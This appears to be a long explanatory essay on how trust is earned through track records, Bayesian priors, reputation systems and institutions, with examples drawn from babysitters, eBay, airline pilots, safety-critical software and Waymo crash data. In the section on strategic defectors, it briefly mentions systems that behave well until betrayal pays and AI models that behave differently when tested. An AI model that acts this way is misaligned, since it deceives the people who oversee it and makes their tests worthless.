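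Both points hold for conversation in general, but speakers aren't equally honest about everything. Hardly anyone has a reason to lie about the way to the station, so monitoring adds almost nothing there. A babysitter whose last employer dismissed her has a reason to lie about why she left, so the general honesty of conversation is much weaker evidence that her account is true. The parents can believe her without checking when she says her bus was late, but they should telephone the family she worked for to find out how she did in that job.

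## Learning from how a particular person has behaved

The babysitter's previous employers have watched her do the job. If they report forty quiet evenings, she had to behave well forty times to earn that report, which is harder than answering a question calmly. How much the report should change the parents' minds depends partly on what they believed before they called.

### Eight good acts

Suppose someone's experience of people amounts to a Beta(9, 1) prior, so he expects a stranger to behave well 90% of the time. He then meets an agent of a kind he knows nothing about and starts from Beta(1, 1), so he expects it to behave well half the time. Every good act adds one to the first number. After eight good acts and no bad ones, his belief about the agent is Beta(9, 1), the same as his belief about a human stranger he has never seen do anything.

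| Good acts seen, with no bad ones | Estimate for the stranger | Estimate for the unknown agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

After eight good acts, the agent's curve is the same as the stranger's starting curve, so he should respond to further evidence about either of them in the same way. We can therefore measure a prior's strength in observations. Here, knowing that someone is an ordinary person is worth eight good acts. With the Beta(19, 1) prior, knowing that someone is a local babysitter would be worth eighteen.

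The number depends on how much people differ, not on how many of them he has met, so it can be just eight even after a lifetime of dealing with people.

After a single bad act, the unknown agent needs many more good ones to reach an average of 0.9. It needs 17 in total, and each further bad act adds another nine.

The formula gives an act from ten years ago the same weight as one from last night, which is a mistake if people change. Jøsang and Ismail's rating system for online sellers includes a forgetting factor. If the factor is 0.9, every earlier act loses a tenth of its weight whenever a new one arrives. Even an endless perfect record then counts as only ten good acts, so the seller's rating can't rise above 11/12, or 92%. One bad sale brings it down to 83%. Without forgetting, a seller with 100 good sales who then cheated someone would fall only from 99% to 98%. Forgetting makes it easier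 to notice that someone has changed, but it also prevents us from becoming very confident in anyone.

### Ten rounds with the same partner

In Berg's trust game, the players interacted once and had no record to learn from. King-Casas, Tomlin and colleagues (2005), in *Getting to Know You*, had 48 pairs play ten rounds, and each player kept the same anonymous partner throughout. In each round, the first player (the investor) could send the second (the trustee) up to 20 units of money. The researchers scanned both players' brains during the game.

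In the study, trustees responded most strongly to how investors had reacted to the trustees' previous repayment. When a trustee cut repayments and the investor answered by sending more, the trustee tended to repay a larger share next time. The investor's generosity in these reactions had a correlation of 0.56 with the trustee's next change in repayment, compared with 0.26 for the change in investment alone and 0.10 for the size of the investment.

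Part of the 0.56 correlation may be a statistical artefact, because the measure subtracts the trustee's own previous change in repayment. A trustee whose repayments vary at random will tend to raise them after a cut, whatever the investor does, and that alone would produce a positive correlation.

A simpler experiment, in which trustees in 21 other pairs guessed each investment before they saw it, gives clearer evidence of learning. Guesses within one unit of the true amount became more common by the middle and late rounds. In the scanned pairs, the timing of activity in the caudate nucleus, a region involved in learning from rewards, also changed. The signal that came before a larger repayment at first peaked about ten seconds after the investment appeared. By rounds seven and eight, it peaked four seconds before the investment appeared, as if trustees had come to expect the investor's move.

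These trustees learned only how their partners behaved when more rounds were to come. An investor who is generous in round five may be protecting his income in round six, so ten generous rounds do not show what he would do if the game were about to end.

### When a story competes with a record

Parents often hear about a babysitter's character before they see her work. Delgado, Frank and Phelps (2005), in *Perceptions of moral character modulate the neural systems of reward*, tested what happens when such a description conflicts with the person's behaviour. Delgado and Dilmore (2008), in *Social and Emotional Influences on Decision Making and the Brain*, describe the method. Participants read about three fictional partners:

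- a volunteer who had rescued a woman from a fire in a club;
- a business graduate who had tried to sell tiles from the space shuttle *Columbia* in online auctions;
- a man who had missed a flight that later crashed, which revealed nothing about his morals.

Participants then played 24 rounds with each partner. In each round, they could keep a dollar or hand it over to be tripled, in which case the partner either split the money or kept it all. The experimenters arranged for all three partners to split the money half the time.

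By the end, participants rated the three men as about equally trustworthy. But they handed money to the rescuer more often than to the tile seller throughout the game. In the brain scans, the caudate nucleus responded differently to good and bad outcomes with the neutral partner, barely differently with the tile seller, and no differently with the rescuer. Delgado and colleagues concluded that what people already believe about someone's morals can make them rely less on feedback.

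A strong prior would justify some of this. Someone who started from Beta(9, 1) for the rescuer and Beta(1, 9) for the tile seller, and saw each of them share 12 times out of 24, should end with estimates of 62% and 38%. However, the participants' ratings no longer differed, so they seem to have kept acting on a difference they no longer believed in. They may have preferred giving money to a man who rescues people. If so, the preference cost them money, because with an even split of the three dollars, handing over the money was worth 75 cents on average and keeping it was worth a dollar.

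### Strangers with familiar faces

People also use one person's record to judge others. In *Stimulus generalization as a mechanism for learning to trust* (FeldmanHall, Dunsmoor and colleagues, 2018), participants played repeated trust games with three men, one of whom turned out to be very trustworthy, one somewhat trustworthy and one untrustworthy. According to *Science explains what makes us trust a stranger*, a news report on the research, the 29 participants then chose new partners from 58 photographs. The researchers had altered 54 of these to look slightly like one of the three men.

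Participants favoured faces that resembled the trustworthy man and avoided those that resembled the cheat, although the likeness was not obvious. Australia Science's *Why do we trust (or mistrust) strangers at first sight?* reports that trust rose or fell steadily with the degree of resemblance. Another 28 people did the same tasks in a brain scanner. The more closely their brain activity when judging a stranger matched their activity when learning about the cheat, the less they trusted the stranger.

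This likeness was made with photo-editing software, so unlike the records of other babysitters, it doesn't help predict how a stranger will behave. Parents who had a babysitter with a round face and a fringe steal from them may feel uneasy about the next one who looks similar, without knowing why.

### Are bad reputations harder to lose?

The reputation of Delgado's tile seller never fully recovered from the newspaper story about him. *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* reports a more hopeful result for people whose bad reputation comes from small misdeeds. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) had participants predict the choices of two "deciders", who could earn money by giving painful electric shocks to someone in another room. The bad decider required about £0.43 to give each extra shock, and the good one £2.40. After each prediction, participants learned what the decider had chosen.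 After every third prediction, they rated the decider's character and how unsure they were about it.

The researchers matched the two sets of choices so that an ideal Bayesian learner would learn equally fast about both deciders, but people learned about them at different rates. In one study, the 163 participants were less certain about the bad decider, with an average uncertainty rating of 33 compared with 24 for the good one, and they changed their beliefs about the bad one more from round to round.

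When the researchers asked 30 other people to predict how most people would choose, the average forecast fell roughly halfway between the two deciders. This counts against the explanation that bad behaviour surprises people because they expect decency. The difference disappeared when participants predicted the scores of good and bad basketball players, so it does not apply to every kind of poor performance. Siegel and colleagues think a potentially threatening person makes observers pay more attention and keep an open mind.

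In a final experiment with 364 people, a decider's behaviour got better or worse partway through. Character ratings moved an average of 19 points for deciders who had started out bad and 15 for those who had started out good. They moved 22 points when behaviour got worse and only 11 when it improved. So people revised bad impressions more readily than good ones, but still responded more strongly to bad behaviour than to good. Todorov (2018), in *Flexible updating of beliefs in order to forgive*, a commentary on this research, points out that one immoral act is often enough to make us think badly of someone, but we are less certain of people's badness than of their goodness.

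The offences were mild, and Siegel and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results apply to crimes such as assault. In the study of 163 people, they also excluded about a third of their recruits because they predicted worse than chance, so the results describe people who were learning reasonably well.

The review *Motivated Cognition in Cooperation* suggests that holding flexible beliefs about people who have cheated makes it possible to cooperate with them later. This only helps if we keep observing how they behave. Parents who dismiss a babysitter after one bad evening, for example, will never see her improve.

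### From one setting to another

After watching the deciders, Siegel's participants could entrust money to each of them in a one-shot trust game. They gave the good decider 7.15 units on average and the bad one 3.36. They had never seen either decider handle anyone else's money, so they were assuming that someone who is reluctant to give shocks will also return money entrusted to them.

Psychologists have long argued about how safe it is to assume that a person will behave in one situation as they did in another. Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and found that the correlation between people's behavior in different situations rarely exceeded about 0.3, which accounts for only 9% of the differences between people.

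Some of his evidence came from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. The average correlation between one test of honesty and another was about 0.23, so a child who cheated in class might well leave stray coins alone. Children were more consistent when the situation stayed nearly the same. Those who copied from an answer key usually did so again on a similar test six months later, with a correlation of about 0.8.

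Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person, as a single exam question is of a student. He had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. Their records from one day were a poor guide to those from another, but averages over many days predicted one another well.

The effect of averaging follows from a standard formula. If any two acts have a correlation of r, the average of n acts and the average of n others have a correlation of

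nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

However, the correlation between the average of n acts and one new act is only

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r),

which can never exceed √r. With Hartshorne and May's figure of 0.23, the two formulas give very different results.

| Acts in the record | Correlation with one new act | Correlation with the average of as many new acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
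| 10 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| No limit | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Epstein and Mischel were therefore both right, but about different predictions. A long and varied record would help the parents a good deal in predicting how the babysitter will do over the next year compared with other babysitters, but much less in predicting how she will handle next Friday, when the child has a fever and the babysitter's boyfriend has just left her.

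The average also has to include behaviour from different situations. In 1982, Mischel and Philip Peake measured conscientiousness in college students through behaviour such as attending lectures and keeping their rooms tidy. Averaging over repeated occasions made the measure of each behaviour much more stable over time, but the correlations between different behaviours stayed low. If the babysitter has arrived on time a hundred times, she will probably be on time again, but her record is only weak evidence that she will be patient.

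Mischel later came to think that much of the inconsistency follows a pattern. In research at a summer camp, Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright found that one child might reliably become aggressive when other children teased him but not when adults scolded him, while another did the reverse. Two such children could have the same average level of aggression and need very different supervision. Parents checking a babysitter's references will learn more by asking what she does when a child refuses to go to bed than by asking whether she is nice.

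They can also count each observation from a different setting as a fraction of an observation. Suppose the babysitter has had 40 good evenings with ten-year-olds, and the parents of a two-year-old decide that each is worth a quarter of an evening with a toddler. Starting from a flat prior, they should estimate her reliability at 11/12, or 92%, instead of the 98% they would get by counting each evening in full. Choosing the fraction takes judgement, but parents who count each evening in full are also choosing a fraction, which is one.

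### The argument over character

In 1999, the philosopher Gilbert Harman drew the more radical conclusion that there may be no such thing as character as people ordinarily understand it. He argued that we credit people with traits because we overlook their situations. Another philosopher, John Doris, accepted in *Lack of Character* (2002) that people have narrow, stable dispositions, such as honesty in exams, but denied that many have broad ones, such as honesty in general.

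Both relied on experiments in which small changes had large effects. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a talk, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who had been told they were late.

Defenders of character have several replies. One is that Aristotle's virtues were supposed to be rare, so an experiment in which most people fall short doesn't refute him. Gopal Sreenivasan argued in 2002 that some of the inconsistency comes from the researchers' definitions. A child who pockets a coin lying on a table may not think of it as stealing, and so may be consistent by his own standards. The psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that the situation's effects in several famous experiments, including Milgram's, were equivalent to correlations of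 roughly 0.4, which is not much larger than the figure Mischel had considered disappointing for personality.

The experiment with the theology students also can't show whether some of them were kinder than others. Being late may make everyone less helpful while the kindest students remain the most likely to stop. The researchers would have had to observe the same students repeatedly to find out.

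The claim that virtue is rare doesn't much help someone decide whom to trust, since it means most people they deal with won't have it. Doris's narrow dispositions are more useful. On Baier's account, people trust someone with a particular thing, and the parents need the babysitter to be reliable only with small children, in their house, in the evening. Her good record in that setting can justify trusting her there even if she cheats at cards.

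### What other people report

Most people who deal with a stranger have no record of how that person has behaved, so they rely on one kept by others. *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* reports that players with trustworthy-looking faces received 42% more money when partners knew nothing else about them. When partners could also see a summary of the players' past behaviour, the advantage shrank to 6%. A public record can therefore replace much of the guesswork.

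Online markets produce such records on a huge scale. In an experiment published in 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues had an established eBay dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and others under new names with little history. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when they could see his long record. The seller and the goods were the same, so the extra amount reflected the value buyers placed on that record.

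But buyers see only what other buyers choose to report. In eBay data from 1999, Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser found that about half of buyers left a rating and 99% of those ratings were positive. Customers who had a bad experience often said nothing, partly because sellers could give them a bad rating in return until eBay stopped allowing this in 2008. Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood estimated that about a fifth of buyers in a sample of rare-coin auctions were at least mildly dissatisfied, though almost none of the ratings were negative.

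Ratings can hide differences between sellers when dissatisfied customers don't leave them. In a made-up example, two sellers each make 2,000 sales, and 60% of satisfied customers leave a positive rating, but only 5% of dissatisfied customers leave a negative one.

| | Careful seller | Careless seller |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 95% | 80% |
| Positive ratings | 1,140 | 960 |
| Negative ratings | 5 | 20 |
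| Positive share of ratings | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| Positive ratings as a share of all sales | 57% | 48% |

The careless seller disappoints four times as many customers, but his published score is less than two points lower. More sales won't correct this and will only make buyers more confident in a misleading number. A buyer who knew how often satisfied and disappointed customers each stay silent could work out the true rates. Even without knowing this, a buyer could compare the sellers by counting silence against them.

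Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested that idea on eBay by dividing each seller's positive ratings by the seller's total sales. The usual scores averaged over 99%, but the new measure averaged about 64% and varied widely. Buyers whose seller scored well on the new measure were more likely to use eBay again, which suggests it reflected real differences in how sellers treated people.

Sellers can also change after earning a good score. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that eBay sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left the site. Some may have been exploiting their good reputation, and others may have been running a failing business. Either way, their earlier ratings would have made them look safer than they had become.

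A babysitter's references have the same weakness as seller ratings, because she chooses who gives them. If she picked three families out of twenty, all three could praise her even though many of her evenings went badly. The parents would learn more by asking for the last three families she worked for, and by noticing if one of them doesn't want to talk.

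## Why a clean record cannot rule out rare disasters

If the babysitter's last three families describe 300 evenings between them without a serious problem, the parents can conclude that she is usually patient and attentive. They can conclude much less about whether she might one day do something terrible, because someone who does terrible things very rarely would probably get through 300 evenings without doing one.

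### The rule of three

If disaster has the same probability p every evening, and one evening doesn't affect the next, the chance of n clean evenings in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of p that would bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true risk were any higher, a clean record this long would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound and the shortcut the rule of three. After 300 clean evenings, the bound is 1%.

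*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who often read that an operation has had no complications. A surgeon who has operated on 60 patients without a death can't exclude a death rate of 5%.

Someone would need about three million days without a disaster, or over 8,000 years, to show that their daily risk of causing one is below one in a million. A babysitter who worked every day for 50 years would have about 18,000 such days, enough to show that the daily risk is below 1 in 6,000. Most parents and airline passengers are far more confident than that, so their confidence can't come from the individual babysitter's or pilot's record.

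The bound is deliberately pessimistic, so using it as a best guess usually overstates the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the overstatement grows when people combine several risks. For example, if a hospital has seen none of ten possible complications in 300 operations, the bound for each is 1%, and adding them up gives 10%. But none of those 300 operations had any of the ten complications, so the bound on the chance of at least one is also 1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends being candid rather than conservative, by putting everything one knows into the prior and using the whole posterior distribution.

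### How much the starting belief matters

Suppose every person is either good or bad. A good person never causes a disaster, and a bad person causes one with probability q = 0.001 on any given day. An observer initially assigns probability π to a particular person being bad, and then sees n days without a disaster.

1. A bad type gets through n days without a disaster with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For 1,000 days, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.
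2. A good type gets through them with probability 1.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person is bad is now

π(1 − q)ⁿ / [π(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − π)].

For an observer who started at 50%, this is 0.184/0.684, or about 27%. For one who started at 0.1%, it is about 0.04%. After the same thousand days, both observers' odds that the person is bad fell to 37% of what they had been. But the first observer still thinks the person is more than 700 times as likely to be bad as the second does.

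The risk on the next day is the probability that the person is bad multiplied by q. For the observer who started at 0.1%, that risk was one in a million before the first day. The observer who started at 50% would need about 6,900 clean days, or nearly 19 years, to reach the same estimate.

Nineteen years is much less than 8,000, but only because this model assumes that anyone dangerous causes disasters fairly often. If they cause disasters less often, the same record is weaker evidence of safety.

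| Daily chance of disaster from a bad type | Probability of a bad type after 1,000 clean days, starting from 50% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | under 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 48% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 0.10% |

A long clean record is therefore a good way to rule out people who are reckless every week, but it hardly helps to rule out those who will do something dangerous only once in their lives.

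### Someone who waits

A strategic defector is a person or system that behaves well until it has more to gain from betrayal. While the stakes are low, it is as safe as a good type, so q is zero and (1 − q)ⁿ is 1 however large n becomes. The formula then returns π, the probability the observer started with, because both types are equally likely to produce a clean record at low stakes. The men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay had made honest sales first, and more honest sales would not have made the painting any safer to buy.

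A spotless record can even count slightly against someone. Suppose an honest babysitter has a 5% chance of some small lapse each evening, such as arriving late, while a defector takes care never to slip. The honest babysitter has only a 13% chance of 40 perfect evenings, so a record that long would raise the probability that a babysitter is a defector from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 130. The real effect is probably smaller, since very conscientious people have spotless records too.

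Behaviour under real temptation is more informative. If a babysitter would steal only sums above £100, the parents learn nothing about her honesty by leaving £20 on the kitchen table for forty evenings, but they might learn a lot by leaving £200 there once. This works only if she doesn't suspect a test, which is also a problem with AI models that behave differently when tested. The parents still wouldn't know what she would do for £5,000. They care most about their child's safety, and they can't test that in the same way, because they would have to give a possibly untrustworthy babysitter a real chance to harm the child.

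### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control airliners. Each critical system was commonly required to have less than a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of catastrophic failure per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

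Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers would wait an average of over 1.1 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. A single failure would still give them only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

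Engineers can also improve the program by fixing faults as they find them, but each later fix helps less because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from one command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

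Littlewood and Strigini then asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean test. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, their formula for the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An observer can reach a more favourable conclusion only by starting with a more favourable belief. In one example, an observer puts the program's chance of lasting a million hours at 46% before a 1,000-hour test, and at 50% after it.

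A strong enough belief in the program's reliability might come from the record of similar programs, such as those the same company wrote with the same methods. Littlewood and Strigini doubted this would be enough. Nobody had a good measure of how similar two programs are, so nobody could tell how much one program's success showed about another. There were also too few cases. If a method has produced ten ultra-reliable programs in ten attempts, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next one an 11/12 chance of being ultra-reliable too, which leaves about an 8% chance that it will fall short.

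*Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a follow-up by Littlewood and Strigini (2011), concluded that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry whether the simulation was realistic and whether they could trust the program that checked the answers. The paper also recommended considering separately the probability that a program has no faults. Careful design and proof support the belief that a program is faultless more directly than they support any particular failure rate. A faultless program is like the good type in the two-type model, and good engineering is a reason to start with a low π.

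### Two hundred and seventy million miles

The best-documented attempt to earn trust through a record is the testing of driverless cars. In 2013, American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless car would need to go about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show that it was at least as safe. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, that demonstrating safety in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

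Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly reached the lower figure. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But some of them were involved in fatal crashes. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. The Waymo cars don't seem to have been at fault in either crash, but the figure for human drivers includes every death on the road, so a fair comparison has to include both.

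If those were the only two deaths, the 95% upper bound rises from 3/n to about 6.3/n. Over 271.3 million miles, that is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human figure of 1.09. Waymo would have to reach about 580 million miles without another death to bring the bound down to the human figure. Human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the miles Waymo has driven so far, and a difference of one death could easily be due to chance.

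Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference in injuries shows up much sooner. RAND told the US Congress that there were 78 injuries per 100 million miles in 2015, about 70 times the number of deaths. Waymo (2026) reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 crashes instead of over 1,000, a gap far too large to be luck. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

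These are Waymo's own figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, found much the same when it compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving in the same places and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the injury crash rate was 81% lower. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and estimated that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard.

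Other drivers seem to have caused most of the serious crashes. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a journalist read the reports of 78 crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, at least where they have driven. They drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The mileage also combines many versions of the software, but the rule of three assumes that the risk stays the same throughout.

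Waymo could build up this record quickly because the same software drives every car. Three thousand cars can log three million days in under three years, which no human driver could do in a lifetime. But if the software has a fault, every car has it, whereas a thousand human drivers are unlikely to develop the same bad habit at the same time. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways in several cities at once because it needed to fix how its cars behaved around construction sites.

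### Using only part of a prior

In an email discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, provided that accident-free miles are the only evidence of safety. Developers usually have other evidence: they may have run simulations, or built a simple backup system that stops the car in an emergency and that engineers can check thoroughly.

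To use such evidence, a Bayesian normally has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can honestly do that. When a test has produced few or no failures, the details they invent can determine the answer. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as being 90% confident that the cars are at least 100 times as safe as human drivers. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the least confidence after the test.

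Zhao and colleagues proved that this least favourable prior contains just two types of car. In the example, it gives 90% probability to cars that only just meet the goal and 10% to cars very slightly more dangerous than human drivers. Much more dangerous cars would soon crash, so the slightly dangerous ones are the hardest to rule out.

The assessor wants to be 95% sure that the cars meet the goal of being at least as safe as human drivers, which means odds of 19 to 1. Someone who starts out 90% confident that they do has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 69 million miles without a death, while someone who starts out 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million. The RAND calculation, which uses no prior, falls between them at 275 million. No number of miles without a death can justify a claim that the cars are safer than the goal requires, because the assessor started with no opinion about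 any higher level of safety.

The savings depend on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest basing it on what share of similar past systems that passed similar checks later turned out to have no safety faults. They accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify in practice.

### Where the human prior comes from

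Airline passengers have the kind of history that Zhao and colleagues recommend. A pilot's record of 10,000 safe flights shows only that the risk of the pilot deliberately crashing is below about 3 in 10,000 per flight. But airlines around the world made very roughly half a billion flights in the 25 years to 2015, and investigators concluded that pilots deliberately caused about five crashes, though some of those findings are disputed. The rate was therefore about one in 100 million flights. A passenger who knows nothing about the pilot can start from this figure, which is 30,000 times lower than the bound from the pilot's own record.

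Passengers can apply other pilots' records to their own pilot because pilots are alike in the ways that matter here. Nearly all want to live and would be horrified to kill their passengers. Airlines also select and examine them. Without that likeness, half a billion flights by other pilots would be no more relevant than a different program's record was to Littlewood and Strigini.

On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. In their 2016 final report, the French accident investigators wrote that his instructors and examiners had judged his professional skills to be above standard. He had interrupted his training in 2008 because of severe depression, and later returned with a medical certificate that depended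 on his staying well. He saw several doctors in the months before the crash. Two weeks before it, one suspected psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Neither Lubitz nor his doctors told the airline.

The crash doesn't show that passengers in general trust pilots too much. With over 30 million flights a year, a risk of one in 100 million per flight would produce such a crash every few years. That estimate was reasonable for a pilot the passengers knew nothing about, but it was too low for Lubitz, whose doctors had information that set him apart from other pilots. Even they could not have predicted what he would do. If his illness had made a deliberate crash 10,000 times as likely, the risk would still have been only 1 in 10,000 per flight. But that is far too high with 150 lives at stake and other pilots available, so the airline would have been right to ground him.

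His record could not have revealed the danger. His examiners had tested how well he could fly, and he flew well. Most of his flights also came before he became ill again, so they were weak evidence about how he would behave afterwards. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, he repeatedly set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet and then changed it back. Nobody noticed because the plane was already descending, and it landed safely, so his record would have shown one more safe flight.

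## Law, reputation and shared interest as grounds for trust

Airline passengers can trust their pilot because the pilot will die too if the plane crashes, which is a simpler reason than the record of other pilots. Many social scientists similarly explain trust between strangers by what a betrayer stands to lose, and think it matters much less whether the strangers' minds are alike. The babysitter wants to be paid, to be hired again and to stay out of prison, and the parents can count on that without knowing how she feels when the child cries.

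### Encapsulated interest

The political scientist Russell Hardin gave this idea its best-known form in his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*. InterPARES Trust, a research project on archives, quotes the central passage, in which Hardin says that I trust you because I think you have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. You want our relationship to continue, so "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests".

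Suppose working for this family is worth £20 more an evening to the babysitter than her next-best option, and after each evening there is a 95% chance that they will need her again. She can expect 0.95/0.05, or 19, more evenings, worth £380. If the parents were certain to notice a theft and dismiss her, she would gain only by stealing more than £380. If they had only a 50% chance of noticing, that threshold would fall to £190. If they were moving abroad tomorrow, it would be zero. Hardin's kind of trust is therefore weakest when a relationship is about to end.

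Baier would call much of this reliance rather than trust, since it doesn't require good will. In *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Farrell describes a similar objection from Laurence Becker, who argued in 1996 that such trust is just knowledge and power, though Farrell thinks Becker oversimplifies. Whatever we call it, the parents still need to know whether the babysitter would behave well on her last evening, and they can't infer that from her interest in future work.

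Hardin (2004) points out that people in a very small, close society have both moral and selfish reasons to cooperate, because their neighbours will punish them if they don't. Either reason might be enough, so good behaviour there is poor evidence of a person's motive, and others may never find out what it is. Hardin thinks cooperation also needs some regulation in a large society, where most people are strangers.

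### Trusting people through institutions

The sociologist Lynne Zucker studied how Americans came to trust strangers in business between 1840 and 1920. Möllering (2005), in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*, explains the three sources of trust that she identified in 1986:

- Past or expected dealings with a particular person, either first-hand or by reputation.
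- Shared characteristics, such as family background or ethnicity, which lead people to expect that they understand things in the same way.
- Institutions, such as professions, banks and laws, which let people form shared expectations without knowing each other or having much in common.

The parents might trust a babysitter because she has worked for their neighbour, grew up in the same village, or has a childcare qualification. Zucker's list includes similarity between people, so it doesn't fully support the claim that people trust someone because of what that person would lose by breaking their trust. Möllering adds that, in Zucker's view, institutions also give people common rules, so a babysitter and a parent who have never met both know roughly what the job involves. Zucker didn't see enforcement as the main role of institutions.

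A qualification helps parents only if they trust the college that awarded it. They could ask who inspects the college, and then who inspects the inspectors. Möllering contrasts two views. Susan Shapiro warned in 1987 that adding controls can make people more dissatisfied, because they also have to trust whoever runs the controls. Niklas Luhmann thought people could rely on the controls without asking who oversees them, partly because they assume everyone else trusts the system.

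In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. Interpersonal trust is confidence in someone's intentions, such as a friend's, and Schneier connects it with morals and reputation. Social trust is the expectation that a stranger will behave reliably, even if we know nothing about their intentions, and he connects it with laws and security technology. Someone who needs a package taken across town can ask a friend or pay the post office. Both may deliver it, but only the postal arrangement can grow into a worldwide service.

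Schneier says that when he flies, he trusts the airline to supply a trained and rested pilot, rather than trusting the particular pilot. That describes most flights well, but even a well-designed system usually depends on some people doing the right thing when nobody is checking. Lubitz's airline could have grounded him only if he or his doctors had reported his illness.

### A role in place of a history

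Film crews and emergency teams often have to work together before their members know each other. In *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996) called the trust that forms in such groups "swift trust". They proposed that it develops faster when people deal with one another in their roles than as individuals, and that blurred roles weaken it. A patient who meets an anaesthetist five minutes before an operation has to rely on knowing what anaesthetists do rather than on knowing this one.

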